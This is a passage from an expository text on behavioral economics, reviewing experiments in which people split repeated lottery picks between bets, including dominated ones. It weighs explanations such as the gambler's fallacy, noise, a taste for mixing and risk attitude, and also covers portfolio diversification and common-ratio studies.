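When a separate ball was drawn for each of the twenty picks, someone who believed in the gambler's fallacy might think the worse bet was due to win. Another 84 students faced the same questions, but a single ball settled all twenty picks, so there were no earlier draws to make a win seem due.

This made no significant difference to the share who mixed in any question. Of the new students, 45% mixed in every setting and 13% in none.

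The gambler's fallacy would have to be very strong to explain even the original result. Agranov and colleagues model it as a weighted average of the true odds and a certainty that the losing bet will win next. With two picks, splitting them looks worthwhile only if the false certainty gets more than half the weight. If the better bet's true chance of winning is 75%, someone who splits because of the fallacy must think it has less than a 37.5% chance of winning again after a win. The required weight is the same for all odds, but students mixed less when the odds were more lopsided.

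Other mistakes give people a reason to mix only when there is a single ball. Suppose that a person hates being wrong many times at once, and that the pain grows with the square of the number of wrong picks. If the better bet wins on balls 1 to 15 and the person picks it s times, the expected pain is

0.75 × (20 − s)² + 0.25 × s².

Picking the better bet every time gives 100. The minimum is 75, at s = 15, which is exact probability matching. With a separate ball for each pick, this person wouldn't mix, because moving a pick to the worse bet only increases the expected number of mistakes. Someone who wrongly thinks that all twenty picks pay can hedge against a single ball, but they wouldn't mix with separate balls either, because the worse bet doesn't protect them.

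| Explanation | Mixing with twenty balls? | Mixing with one ball? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong gambler's fallacy | Yes | No |
| Matching the most likely number of wins | Yes | No |
| Pain that grows faster than the number of mistakes | No | Yes |
| Belief that all twenty picks pay | No | Yes |
| Enjoyment of varied picks | Yes | Yes |
| What students did | Yes | Yes |

It is more likely that most students didn't think about how many balls the experimenter would draw than that two different mistakes gave the same result. The gambler's fallacy could in principle explain the mixing in one version and regret the mixing in the other, but it would be quite a coincidence if they produced equal amounts of mixing in all four settings.

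### One pick at a time

A person can know which bet is better and still fail to ask, for each pick, what they would want if that pick were the one that paid. Agranov and colleagues tested this with 93 new students, who made their picks one at a time. The computer had chosen the paying pick in advance, and after each pick the student learned whether it was the one that paid. If it was, the question ended. So a student making the seventh pick knew that the first six didn't count, and that there would be no eighth pick if the seventh was the one that paid.

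Mixing in the dominated bets fell from 64% to 41%. Some students' questions ended after only a few picks, so this comparison excludes sequences too short for mixing to show up. Including them gives essentially the same result. Mixing between the gamble and the sure $15 didn't change significantly.

The same students then answered the original version, with all twenty picks on one screen. Mixing in the dominated bets stayed low, at 45%. The table leaves out the games because this group didn't play them.

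| Where the student mixed | Main experiment | One ball for all picks | Original version, after picking one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominated bets and gamble-or-cash questions | 58% | 56% | 38% |
| Gamble-or-cash questions only | 7% | 11% | 19% |
| Dominated bets only | 6% | 13% | 8% |
| Neither | 29% | 20% | 35% |

About a third of those who would have mixed in the dominated bets seem to have learned not to, and they still avoided it when the format changed back. Many of them kept mixing between the gamble and the cash, as theories of a preference for mixtures predict for people who no longer make the mistake.

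Agranov and colleagues conclude that mixing between the gamble and the cash reflects what people really want. Their experiment supports this only weakly. It shows that the mixing doesn't come from the oversight that the one-at-a-time format corrects, but the mixing could still come from noise in how people value a gamble against cash, which that format wouldn't remove.

### One pick only

Finally, these 93 students answered each question just once. They almost always chose the better bet, whatever the odds.

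| Chance of $25 in the better bet | Chose the better bet over the worse one | Chose the better bet over a sure $15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 91% | 11% |
| 0.60 | 94% | 19% |
| 0.65 | 98% | 25% |
| 0.70 | 98% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 99% | 57% |
| 0.80 | 98% | 75% |

So the students could tell which bet was better. They picked the worse bet less often than the frequencies in their twenty picks implied, and the difference is significant in all six questions. Between the gamble and the cash, they leaned further towards cash at low odds, and further towards the gamble at high odds, than their twenty picks implied, but not all of these differences are significant.

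### Asking people not to mix

People who see twenty identical questions on one screen might think they are supposed to vary their answers. To test this, Agranov and colleagues reran the experiment online, using only the odds of 0.55 and 0.80. One group of 82 people saw the original instructions. Another 78 also saw a sentence in bold red that asked them, as a favor to the researchers, to choose the same bet all twenty times. De Quidt and colleagues had earlier found that this kind of sentence shifted behavior in all eleven tasks they tried, by 0.6 standard deviations on average.

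Asking participants to stop mixing had no detectable effect. People who mix to please the experimenter should have complied. With about 80 people in each group, however, a drop of ten percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed, and some online participants may not have read the request. The test rules out a large effect but not a modest one.

### The theories that fail

Betweenness models fail as soon as people strictly prefer to mix, and dominated mixing eliminates many of the remaining theories. With only two prizes, all that matters after reduction is P, the overall chance of $25, and every pick on the worse bet lowers it. Any theory that values a higher P therefore predicts no mixing:

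- **Rank-dependent utility** gives a value of u($5) + f(P) × (u($25) − u($5)). People may distort P as much as they like, but f rises with P, so they should want the highest P available.
- **Cautious expected utility** uses the lowest of several certainty equivalents. Each of them rises with P, so the lowest one does too.
- **Regret theory**, in Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's version, adds some joy to the $25 when the other bet would have lost, and subtracts some regret from the $5 when the other bet would have won. The two adjusted values are the same for both bets, and the better bet gives the higher one more often.

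Quadratic utility and the theory in *Deliberately Stochastic* fail for the same reason, because both also respect dominance.

This argument does not apply to one kind of probability weighting, in which a person weights the chance of each prize separately, so that a lottery is worth w(P) u($25) + w(1 − P) u($5). The two weights need not add up to one, and taking some chance away from $25 can increase their total. Agranov and colleagues found a function w that would make someone put 17 of the 20 picks on the better bet when the odds are 0.80. But to explain mixing when the odds are 0.55, w must be steeper at a probability of 0.45 than at 0.55, whereas in George Wu and Richard Gonzalez's 1996 estimates it grows steeper from about 0.40 upwards.

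A more general argument rules out every theory in which people rank lotteries by their final probabilities, whether or not those rankings respect dominance. When the odds are 0.80, students can divide their picks to reach any overall chance of $25 from 0.20 to 0.80, in steps of 0.03. When the odds are 0.75, they can reach 0.25 to 0.75. The wider range includes everything in the narrower one, apart from small gaps between the steps.

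A student who puts 16 of 20 picks on the better bet when its odds are 0.80 gets a 0.68 chance of $25, and must prefer that to any other chance between 0.20 and 0.80. When the odds are 0.75, the student can still get about the same chance by putting 17 picks on the better bet, so it should still be the favorite. A student who matches probabilities makes only 15 such picks and gets a 0.625 chance. This breaks a basic rule of consistent choice, that the best option on a long menu is also the best on any shorter menu that includes it. Agranov and colleagues found violations in 82% of the pairs of questions where the choices allowed a test.

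The 82% is a strict count, because it includes students who aim for roughly 0.68 and land slightly to one side. Even so, the overall pattern is evidence against a fixed ideal. When the odds are 0.65 or lower, a student can't reach 0.68 and gets closest by putting all twenty picks on the better bet. A student with a fixed ideal should therefore stop mixing as the odds get closer to even, but in the experiment mixing was most common at those odds.

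### What survives

Since people don't seem to aim for particular final probabilities, a theory of their mixing can't assume that they reduce the picks and the die to a single lottery. Some well-known theories avoid this assumption but still hold that improving the bet on one face of the die always improves the whole gamble. These theories can't explain the mixing either, because they imply that anyone who prefers the better bet in a single choice should pick it all twenty times.

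Agranov and colleagues find that one version of the bonus for spreading one's choices can account for most of the behavior. In this version, the bonus depends on how the person divides the twenty picks, not on the final chance of $25, so it can outweigh the loss from picking a dominated bet.

Siegel's model from around 1960 is a special case in which the bonus is proportional to (k/20) × (1 − k/20), where k is the number of picks on the better bet. If a correct guess earns one point on either bet, and the bonus has the same weight as correct guesses, the best k is the number of balls on which the better bet wins. The best k is therefore 11 when that bet's chance of winning is 0.55 and 16 when it is 0.80. The mixers averaged 11.6 and 15.5.

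The general version also predicts that people will choose the gamble over the sure $15 more often as its odds improve. The six questions give 15 pairs in which to check this. Only 18% of the mixers fit the prediction in all 15, but the average mixer violated it in just 2.67, nearly always between neighboring odds such as 0.75 and 0.80. Someone who answered at random would violate it in about half.

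That is a respectable fit, though Agranov and colleagues admit that the theory comes close to assuming what it should explain. The theory also doesn't predict that people mix less when they pick one at a time, since they can still spread their remaining picks in the same proportions. One possible repair is to treat the bonus as the effort saved by not thinking hard about each pick. Picking one at a time might make thinking easier and so reduce the bonus. This would also explain why the effect carried over to the original format, if students who had worked out the answer no longer needed to think about it.

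Shengwu Li's theory of obvious dominance doesn't explain the difference between the two formats, though it does explain a similar pattern in auctions, where people bid more sensibly when the price rises step by step than when they submit sealed bids. In his theory, an option is obviously dominant if its worst outcome is at least as good as the best outcome of any alternative. Always picking the better bet is obviously dominant in both formats if the outcome is the bet that pays, and in neither if the outcome is the money, because the better bet can still pay only $5.

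### Where dominated mixing almost disappears

Other experimenters have seen hardly any mixing when one lottery is dominated. In Agranov and Ortoleva's 2017 experiment, no more than 6% of the students varied their answers to any one question with a dominated lottery. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reused pairs of lotteries from that experiment. When one lottery in a pair dominated the other, only 4 of their 103 students varied their answers, and one chose an urn that held both lotteries.

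The smaller number of answers these students gave, three or four instead of twenty, doesn't fully explain the difference. A mixer who picks the better option an average of 15.5 times out of twenty would vary their answers to three questions about half the time. If a quarter of the 2017 students had mixed this way, about 13% would have varied their answers to three questions in a row.

Agranov and colleagues would explain the contrast by their conjecture that state-by-state dominance stops people from mixing, since it held in the 2017 questions but not in the cage. Three rules, each less demanding than the one before, separate the cases:

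- Never swap a pick for one you like less. Someone who follows this rule never mixes at all, except between options they like equally.
- Never swap a pick for one with worse odds. This forbids mixing in all dominated bets.
- Never swap a pick for one that pays less on some balls and more on none. This forbids mixing only when the dominance holds ball by ball.

The students who mixed in the dominated bets broke the first two rules. None of the questions they answered tested the third rule, so the data are consistent with the conjecture but don't establish it.

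The evidence against the conjecture comes from choices between two sums of money. The larger sum is better in every state, so the conjecture implies that nobody should mix the two. Adeney describes a follow-up to Feldman and Rehbeck's slider study, *An Experiment on the Integration of Monetary and Subjective Value* by Rehbeck and Stelnicki (2024), that let people mix such sums. Adeney reports that more than 70% of the mixtures gave some weight to the smaller sum. Any true mixture gives weight to both sums, so the 70% is presumably a share of all answers, including those that gave the smaller sum no weight.

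The 70% figure shows that state-by-state dominance doesn't reliably prevent mixing. This counts against the conjecture, because even someone who can't read a table of balls or add up probabilities knows that more money is better. But the figure doesn't show how many people wanted the smaller sum to have a chance, because it includes any positive weight, however small. If people set the weights on a slider, as in the earlier study, anyone who stopped a little short of the end would count as mixing. To distinguish these cases from deliberate mixing, we would need to know the sizes of the weights and how often the same person made the same choice.

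Zhou's hedging experiment, in which people divided tickets between two options, comes closer to testing the conjecture because the design without a hedge also had state-by-state dominance. People mixed less in that design, as the conjecture predicts, but only modestly.

| Study | What people did | Did the better option pay at least as much in every state? | Mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agranov and Ortoleva | Answered three times in a row, and four times spaced out | Yes | At most 6% of students in any question |
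| Alós-Ferrer and colleagues | Answered four times, spaced out, then chose an urn | Pairs from the 2017 study | 4 of 103 varied, 1 chose a mixed urn |
| Agranov and colleagues | Made twenty picks on one screen | No | 64% of students in at least one question |
| Zhou | Divided tickets | No in one design, yes in the other | 65% of choices in the first, somewhat fewer in the second |
| Rehbeck and Stelnicki | Created mixtures of two sums | Yes | Over 70% of mixtures |

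Across these studies, mixing seems to vary more with how people give their answers than with the kind of dominance. It is common when people have something to divide, such as twenty picks or a stack of tickets, and rare when they answer the same question again on a new screen. The urns are an exception, since almost nobody chose a mixture there even though they could. But people choose an urn once from a list, much like the single pick between two bets, where most students also chose well.

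Being asked to divide something can't be the only reason people mix, because 41% of students still mixed when they picked one at a time. But their screen showed all twenty picks, with the later ones greyed out, so they could still see a set to fill in. A cleaner test would compare the two kinds of dominance in the same format, with twenty picks between bets A and B and twenty between A and C, where C pays $25 on five of the balls that also win for A.

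### Are mixers just noisier people?

Noisy valuation could also explain the finding that mixing is a stable trait, if some people are more careless than others. Careless people would give varied answers to bets, games and choices between a gamble and cash, while careful people would give the same answer throughout. That would produce one large group that mixes everywhere and a smaller one that never does. It would also explain why mixers pick the worse bet less often when the odds are more lopsided. The students who always mixed were less consistent across two questions about risky investments, which fits this explanation.

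The correlation between settings, which ranges from 0.35 to 0.71, is weak evidence for a taste for randomizing, because noise would also produce it. Adeney gives the noise account some further support, since participants mostly leaned towards the same lottery when they saw their own mixtures again.

The single choices are much harder to reconcile with this reply. If students had picked the worse bet because they occasionally misjudged it, they should have done so at the same rate when they had only one pick. Judging by their earnings, students in the main experiment put about 13% of their picks on the worse bet. Students who had gone through the one-at-a-time version put 8% to 9% of their twenty picks on it, but took it less than 4% of the time when they made a single choice.

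At odds of 0.80 the contrast is sharper, because only 2% took the worse bet in a single choice. If every student had a 2% chance of error on each of twenty picks, fewer than 1% would put three or more picks on the worse bet, the threshold for counting as a mixer. Careless people might make most of the errors, but an average error rate of 2% would produce at most about 8% mixers, however the errors were spread across people. In the online group that saw the request not to mix, the 95% confidence interval for the share of mixers was 19% to 38%. The online participants were a different group from the students, but the online and laboratory results for this question didn't differ significantly.

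Defenders of the noise view could say that people choose less carefully when a pick has a one-in-twenty chance of counting than when it is sure to count if the question does, and they are probably partly right. The single choices also came last, when the students had already seen each question twice, so practice may have helped.

Neither point explains why mixing fell when students picked one at a time. The first pick in that version had the same one-in-twenty chance of counting as a pick in the original. The chance rose with later picks, which may have made students more careful, but mixing stayed at 45% when all the picks returned to one screen and the chance went back to one in twenty. Random error should also vary the answers more across twenty separate decisions than on one screen, yet mixing fell, and only in the dominated bets. Practice could have caused this drop, but that would mean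 students had learned how to think about the problem, and that their earlier mixing was a mistake in reasoning, not random error in judging the bets.

The noise view has better support in choices between the gamble and the sure $15. Single choices shifted gradually from the cash to the gamble as the odds rose, and changing the format did not reduce mixing. These experiments cannot show whether a student who splits picks between the two values the gamble imprecisely or wants some of each.

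The 45% who still mixed in the dominated bets after practicing with one pick at a time are the hardest to explain. In the final questionnaire, most students said they had randomized on purpose, and they gave coherent reasons. Agranov and colleagues also cite Nielsen and Rehbeck, who asked people the same lottery question twice and found that those who gave different answers usually changed one when they saw the conflict. Agranov's students didn't see what their split picks had cost them in expected earnings, and nobody asked whether they wanted to change them.

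## What risk attitude does and does not explain

Neither caution nor a taste for gambling can explain why students put some of their picks on a dominated bet, since expected utility gives cautious people and gamblers the same reason to avoid it. Risk attitude matters much more once people can lose money or refuse to play. A cautious person may then sensibly turn down a gamble that pays well on average, and a bold person may sensibly take one that loses money on average, whereas picking a dominated bet is a mistake for both.

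### Losing bets and sure zeros

Suppose a wheel comes up red 75% of the time and white the rest. A correct bet wins $1 and a wrong one loses $1. Betting on red brings 0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $1 = $0.50 on average, and betting on white brings −$0.50. Someone who matches the odds bets on red three times out of four and wins 62.5% of the time, which brings

0.625 × $1 − 0.375 × $1 = $0.25.

Matching halves the expected gain and raises the chance of losing a dollar, whatever a person's attitude to risk. In Siegel and Goldstein's experiment, the group that could win or lose five cents faced these odds and came close to always choosing the likelier light.

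White has a negative expected value and is also dominated by red. These are separate faults, as we can see by letting people pass and keep their money. Passing is worth zero, 50 cents less than red, but red doesn't dominate it because red can lose a dollar. A person should pass if losing a dollar hurts more than three times as much as winning one pleases. Neither white nor passing dominates the other, because white can win or lose.

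| Options | Risk-averse | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red or white | Red | Red | Red |
| Red or pass | Red, or pass if a loss hurts more than three times as much as a win pleases | Red | Red |
| White or pass | Pass | Pass | Pass, or white if a win pleases more than three times as much as a loss hurts |

Risk attitude affects the best choice only when passing is possible. Even then, it gives people no reason to mix unless they are indifferent between the two options.

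In the experiments by Agranov and colleagues, choosing between a gamble and a sure $15 has the same structure as choosing between red and passing. Subtracting $15 from every prize turns the gamble into a win or loss of $10 and the cash into a sure zero. The gamble's average gain over the cash runs from $1, when the chance of $25 is 0.55, to $6, when it is 0.80. Students who took the cash all twenty times gave up that gain on average. A cautious person can have good reason to do so, but no student has a comparable reason to pick the worse of the two bets.

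### Staking money on an asset with no expected return

People can also choose how much to risk. Suppose a person has wealth w and puts a stake a into an asset that returns x for each dollar staked, where x is negative if the asset loses. The person ends up with w + ax and chooses the stake that makes the average utility, E u(w + ax), as large as possible. Raising the stake slightly changes average utility at the rate

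E[u′(w + ax) x],

where u′ is the extra utility from one more dollar. When the stake is zero, wealth is w whatever the asset does, so u′(w) is a constant and the rate becomes

u′(w) E[x].

Since more money is better, u′(w) is positive, so whether the first cent staked raises expected utility depends only on the sign of the asset's expected return, E[x]. If E[x] is zero or negative, the first cent does not help. For a risk-averse person, each further cent helps less than the one before, because an extra dollar is worth less after a win and more after a loss, so the best stake is zero. If E[x] is positive, even a very cautious person should stake something.

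A risk-neutral person expects to gain E[x] from every dollar staked, so they stake everything if E[x] is positive, nothing if it is negative, and are indifferent among all stakes if it is zero. For a risk-seeker, each dollar staked adds more expected utility than the one before, so they too should stake everything or nothing.

The table shows certainty equivalents for various stakes when people start with $100 and the asset is equally likely to double the stake or lose it.

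| Stake | Risk-averse (u = √x) | Risk-neutral (u = x) | Risk-seeking (u = x²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100.00 | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| $10 | $99.75 | $100.00 | $100.50 |
| $50 | $93.30 | $100.00 | $111.80 |
| $100 | $50.00 | $100.00 | $141.42 |

Choosing a stake is different from mixing. If the cautious person tosses a coin to decide between staking nothing and staking $50, the toss is worth $96.62 to them. This is between the values of the two stakes, as expected utility requires.

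### People who buy a losing ticket

In *Skewness Seeking in a Dynamic Portfolio Choice Experiment*, Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (2017) tested whether people avoid such assets. They analyzed the choices of 117 people in Los Angeles who managed a small sum over many rounds, dividing it in each round between a safe asset that returned 3% and a risky one that returned 6% on average, with large swings. After 150 rounds, participants could also buy a $1 ticket in each round. The ticket paid $20 with a probability of 0.04, so it lost 20 cents on average, and its result didn't depend on their other assets.

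Only 16% of the participants never bought a ticket. Another 29% bought some at first and then stopped, and 55% kept buying throughout. Those who kept buying were two to four times as likely to buy in the last round of a series as in any other round.

Simple risk-seeking is a poor explanation, because the same people were fairly cautious with the rest of their money. On average they put more into the safe asset than the risky one, whereas a risk-neutral person would have put everything into the risky one. Both choices could come from a utility function that flattens over small sums and steepens over large ones, or from giving small probabilities extra weight. Someone who treats a probability as its square root would act as if the ticket had a 0.2 chance of paying $20, and would value it at $4.

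The 29% who stopped buying seem to have learned something, which suggests some purchases were mistakes. But the experiment isn't a clean test of mixing, because people's wealth changed from round to round, and someone who bought a ticket in one round but not the next may have had a reason to switch.

### When an asset with no return is worth holding

The rule that a cautious person stakes nothing on an asset with no expected return has one important exception. If the person already holds a risk, their wealth W is uncertain before they stake anything, and the rate at a stake of zero becomes

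E[u′(W) x] = E[u′(W)] E[x] + Cov(u′(W), x).

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the asset tends to pay when the person is poor and an extra dollar matters most. It can outweigh a negative expected return, which is why cautious people buy fire insurance even though they lose money on it on average.

In *Irrational Diversification*, Baltussen and Post built an experiment around an asset of this kind. They gave 107 economics and finance students, trained in portfolio theory, several sets of assets to invest in. Each asset's payoff depended on which of three equally likely scenarios occurred. In one task, the payoffs for investing everything in a single asset were as follows.

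| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth asset | −€50 | €25 | €125 | €33.33 |
| Middling asset | −€25 | €0 | €75 | €16.67 |
| Hedge | €50 | −€75 | €25 | €0 |
| Three-quarters growth, one quarter hedge | −€25 | €0 | €100 | €25 |

The hedge has an expected value of zero and looks unattractive on its own, but it pays when the growth asset loses, so a cautious person who holds the growth asset has good reason to buy some. The portfolio in the last row pays at least as much as the middling asset in every scenario, and €25 more in the third, so nobody should hold any of the middling asset, whatever their attitude to risk.

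About two-thirds of the students held some of it anyway, and 43% held none of the hedge. In total, 78.5% chose a dominated portfolio, and the average student gave up at least €3.76 of expected winnings. Students brought €25 of their own money to cover possible losses and earned about €50 on average.

Risk attitude can't explain these results, because the test for dominance allows any attitude to risk, including risk seeking. Baltussen and Post also applied a stricter test, which rejects every portfolio that no risk-averse person would choose. In this task it rejected the same 78.5% of portfolios, so no student had chosen a portfolio that made sense only for a risk seeker.

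Their explanation is that people judge each asset by itself, drop the ones that look bad, and divide their money among the rest, often equally. To test this, the researchers replaced the hedge with a ready-made blend of half growth asset and half hedge. Students could already have made this blend themselves, but its payoffs looked respectable, and the share of dominated portfolios fell to 49.5%. In *Correlation Neglect in Portfolio Choice*, Eyster and Weizsäcker (2016) likewise found that people behaved very differently in pairs of problems with identical sets of attainable returns, because they largely treated correlated assets as if they were unrelated.

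These students overlooked a hedge that would have helped them, while many people in Zhou's experiment hedged with tickets where hedging couldn't help. The two errors are compatible if people judge safety by how a portfolio looks. The students' result also limits the conjecture that people don't mix when one option is better state by state. The better portfolio was better state by state, but the students had to assemble it before they could see that.

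The same kind of error can appear in a simpler portfolio task, where there is no hedge to find. In *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021) analyzed three large surveys in the Netherlands and the United States, in which 3,724 people each divided a budget between two accounts 25 times. Only one account paid out, with equal odds for each, but points in one usually cost more than points in the other.

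Suppose the budget buys 60 points in the cheap account, 30 in the expensive one, or any combination in between. Someone could spend it all on 10 cheap points and 25 expensive ones. Buying 25 cheap points and 10 expensive ones instead gives the same even chance of 25 or 10 points and costs only three-quarters as much. Buying more points in the expensive account than in the cheap one is therefore dominated, whatever the person's risk attitude.

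Only five people made choices that fitted risk-averse expected utility exactly, though the test is strict, since one careless click can break the fit. Echenique and colleagues measure how far everyone else was from fitting, and a large part of that distance comes from people buying too much of the more expensive account. Risk seeking doesn't explain this, because a risk-neutral or risk-seeking person would put everything into the cheaper account every time, and about 76% of the sample never put everything into one account. Younger people and those who scored higher on cognitive tests came closer to expected utility, as we would expect if many of the departures were mistakes.

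### Who faces a close call

The curvature of a utility function can't make anyone strictly prefer a mixture, but risk attitude may still predict who mixes. When neither option dominates the other, risk attitude determines which people find the two nearly equal, and that is when people who value options noisily or can't make up their minds will vary their answers most.

In the questions about a sure $15, for each person there is some chance of winning $25 that makes the gamble exactly as good as the cash.

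| Utility function | Chance of $25 that makes the gamble as good as $15 |
|---|---|
| x² (risk-seeking) | 0.33 |
| x (risk-neutral) | 0.50 |
| √x (mildly cautious) | 0.59 |
| ln x (more cautious) | 0.68 |
| −1/x (very cautious) | 0.83 |

Agranov and colleagues used gambles with chances of winning from 0.55 to 0.80. Risk-neutral and risk-seeking students should prefer the gamble throughout this range, and more strongly as the chance rises. Only risk-averse students should be close to indifferent, so they should do most of the mixing even if nobody likes mixing for its own sake.

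The way mixing changed with the odds fits this. When the chance of $25 was 0.55, about two-thirds of the students didn't mix, and the vast majority of these took the cash every time. As the chance rose, more students mixed, and the mixers' average number of gamble picks rose from 6.1 to 9.8 out of twenty. Better odds bring a cautious person closer to a tie between the gamble and the cash. In the dominated bets, better odds reduced mixing, since they widen the gap between the better bet and the worse one.

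A taste for mixtures would often produce the same pattern, though.

### Do cautious people mix more?

In Agranov and Ortoleva's 2017 experiment, students could invest any of their 100 tokens in a project that was equally likely to return 2.5 times their stake or nothing. Those who kept any tokens counted as risk-averse. The table shows how risk aversion correlated with each kind of mixing among the 80 students.

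| | Varied answers when spaced out | Varied answers when in a row | Paid for the coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back some tokens | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Number of tokens invested | −0.12 | −0.09 | −0.04 |
| Made Allais-type choices | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that mixing is generally unrelated to risk aversion but is related to Allais-type choices. The figures don't support such a sharp contrast. With 80 people, a correlation has to be about 0.22 to be significant at the 5% level, and only two of the nine in the table reach that. The largest of the nine, at 0.22, is for risk aversion. Its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.42, and the true value of the 0.14 correlation with Allais-type choices could be anywhere from −0.08 to 0.35. Both links are weak and probably positive, but we can't say that one is stronger.

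Mixing also did not depend on the students who violated expected utility in the Allais questions. Agranov and Ortoleva repeated their analysis with only the 35 students who held back some tokens and made no Allais-type choices. Depending on the utility function assumed, these students were 38 to 43 percentage points more likely to change their answers when a question was repeated in a row if the question was hard, after controlling for the utility gap. For the whole group, the figure was 40 to 47. Cautious expected utility can accommodate this only if these students had a bias that the few Allais questions missed but that would have appeared with other prizes.

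Agranov and colleagues gave their students two investment tasks with $10 each and counted anyone who held back money in at least one as cautious. Cautious students mixed more, with a correlation of 0.21 in the choices between the gamble and the cash, 0.17 in the dominated bets, and 0.07 to 0.19 in the games. These effects are small, and even the largest accounts for only about 4% of the variation in who mixes. They are also less certain than the reported significance levels suggest. The appendix marks a correlation of 0.14, for the dominated bet with the best odds, as significant at the 1% level. But even among all 168 students who did the investment tasks in the two main versions of the experiment, a correlation that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

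Close calls could explain the 0.21, but not the 0.17, because nobody is nearly indifferent between a dominated bet and the bet that dominates it. Some cautious students may have thought that splitting their picks made them safer, as false diversification predicts. Alternatively, both measures may reflect a habit of dividing things up. A person with this habit would split twenty picks between two bets and would also invest only part of their $10 in a project. They would then appear risk-averse in the investment task, whatever the shape of their utility function.

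### What the investment task measures

The investment task is popular because it is quick and easy to explain, but it measures risk attitude only roughly. The project returns 25% on average, so risk-neutral and risk-seeking people should both invest everything. In the 2017 experiment, 30 of the 80 students did, and we can't tell from the task which of them liked risk. So none of the correlations above compare risk-seekers with anyone else. If risk-seekers mix to make their results more variable, as Agranov and colleagues suggest they might, these experiments wouldn't detect it.

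The sums are also too small for the usual interpretation. In the 2017 task, the 100 tokens were worth $1. A person with square-root utility should invest a third of their total wealth in such a project, so anyone with more than $3 should invest the whole dollar. Yet 63% of the students held some back. Either they treated the dollar as all the money they had, or they were responding to something other than the curvature of their utility, such as a dislike of losing money they had just been given.

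Risk attitude is harder to measure in people who mix. The two tasks that Agranov and colleagues used to measure it should rank people in much the same order. The correlation between the tasks was 0.88 for students who never mixed and 0.73 for those who mixed in every setting. In the version with a single ball, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.86. Measurement error tends to weaken any correlation between risk attitude and mixing, so the true link may be somewhat stronger than the measured one.

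More fundamentally, the share people invest in a gamble may not reveal how much they like it. Charness and Gneezy (2003), in *Portfolio Choice and Risk Attitudes*, tested whether people invest a larger share in a lottery the more they like it. They found counterexamples and "no simple relation" between liking a lottery and investing in it.

### The common-ratio effect

A larger experiment better supports the link with Allais-type choices. *An Experimental and Theoretical Investigation of Decision-Making Under Risk* (Lucia, 2024) reports an online study, joint with Shunto Kobayashi, in which 500 people chose between lotteries. Part of the study tested the common-ratio effect, the Allais-type switch that Kahneman and Tversky found when they divided every chance of winning by four.

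The other part tested attitudes to mixing with two questions. In one, people chose between a sure sum and an even mixture of that sum with a gamble. In the other, they chose between the same mixture and the gamble. Someone who takes the mixture both times likes mixing, and someone who refuses it both times dislikes it. Most earlier designs couldn't detect a dislike of mixing, because people could show only whether they wanted a mixture.

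People violated expected utility in about 47% of these pairs of answers, taking the mixture both times in roughly 26% of cases and refusing it both times in roughly 21%. Under expected utility, the mixture's value is exactly halfway between those of the sure sum and the gamble, so noise that is equally strong in both questions should produce the two patterns equally often. Only the gap of about five percentage points is therefore evidence of a taste for mixing, and many people showed the opposite pattern.

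Lucia and Kobayashi repeated both tests with 25 combinations of prizes and odds. Across these combinations, the share of violations that fit the common-ratio effect in one test had a correlation of 0.63 with the share that showed a liking for mixtures in the other. Noise of equal strength can't easily explain this, because it would produce as many violations from disliking mixtures as from liking them in every combination. Cumulative prospect theory, a version of rank-dependent utility, predicted a negative correlation when they fitted it to the choices.

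Cautious expected utility links the two behaviors, but it doesn't explain this result either. Every mixture in the experiment combined a gamble with a sure sum, and a cautious person never gains from such a mixture. The 0.63 correlation is across lotteries, so it shows that some prizes and odds bring out both behaviors, but it doesn't show whether the same people exhibit both.

In a second experiment, Lucia asked people how confident they were in each choice. They violated the independence axiom more often when they were unsure, mostly by choosing a risky lottery over a sure sum. This goes against the rule "when in doubt, choose certainty", which the cautious theory assumes, and suggests that doubt doesn't always make people more careful.
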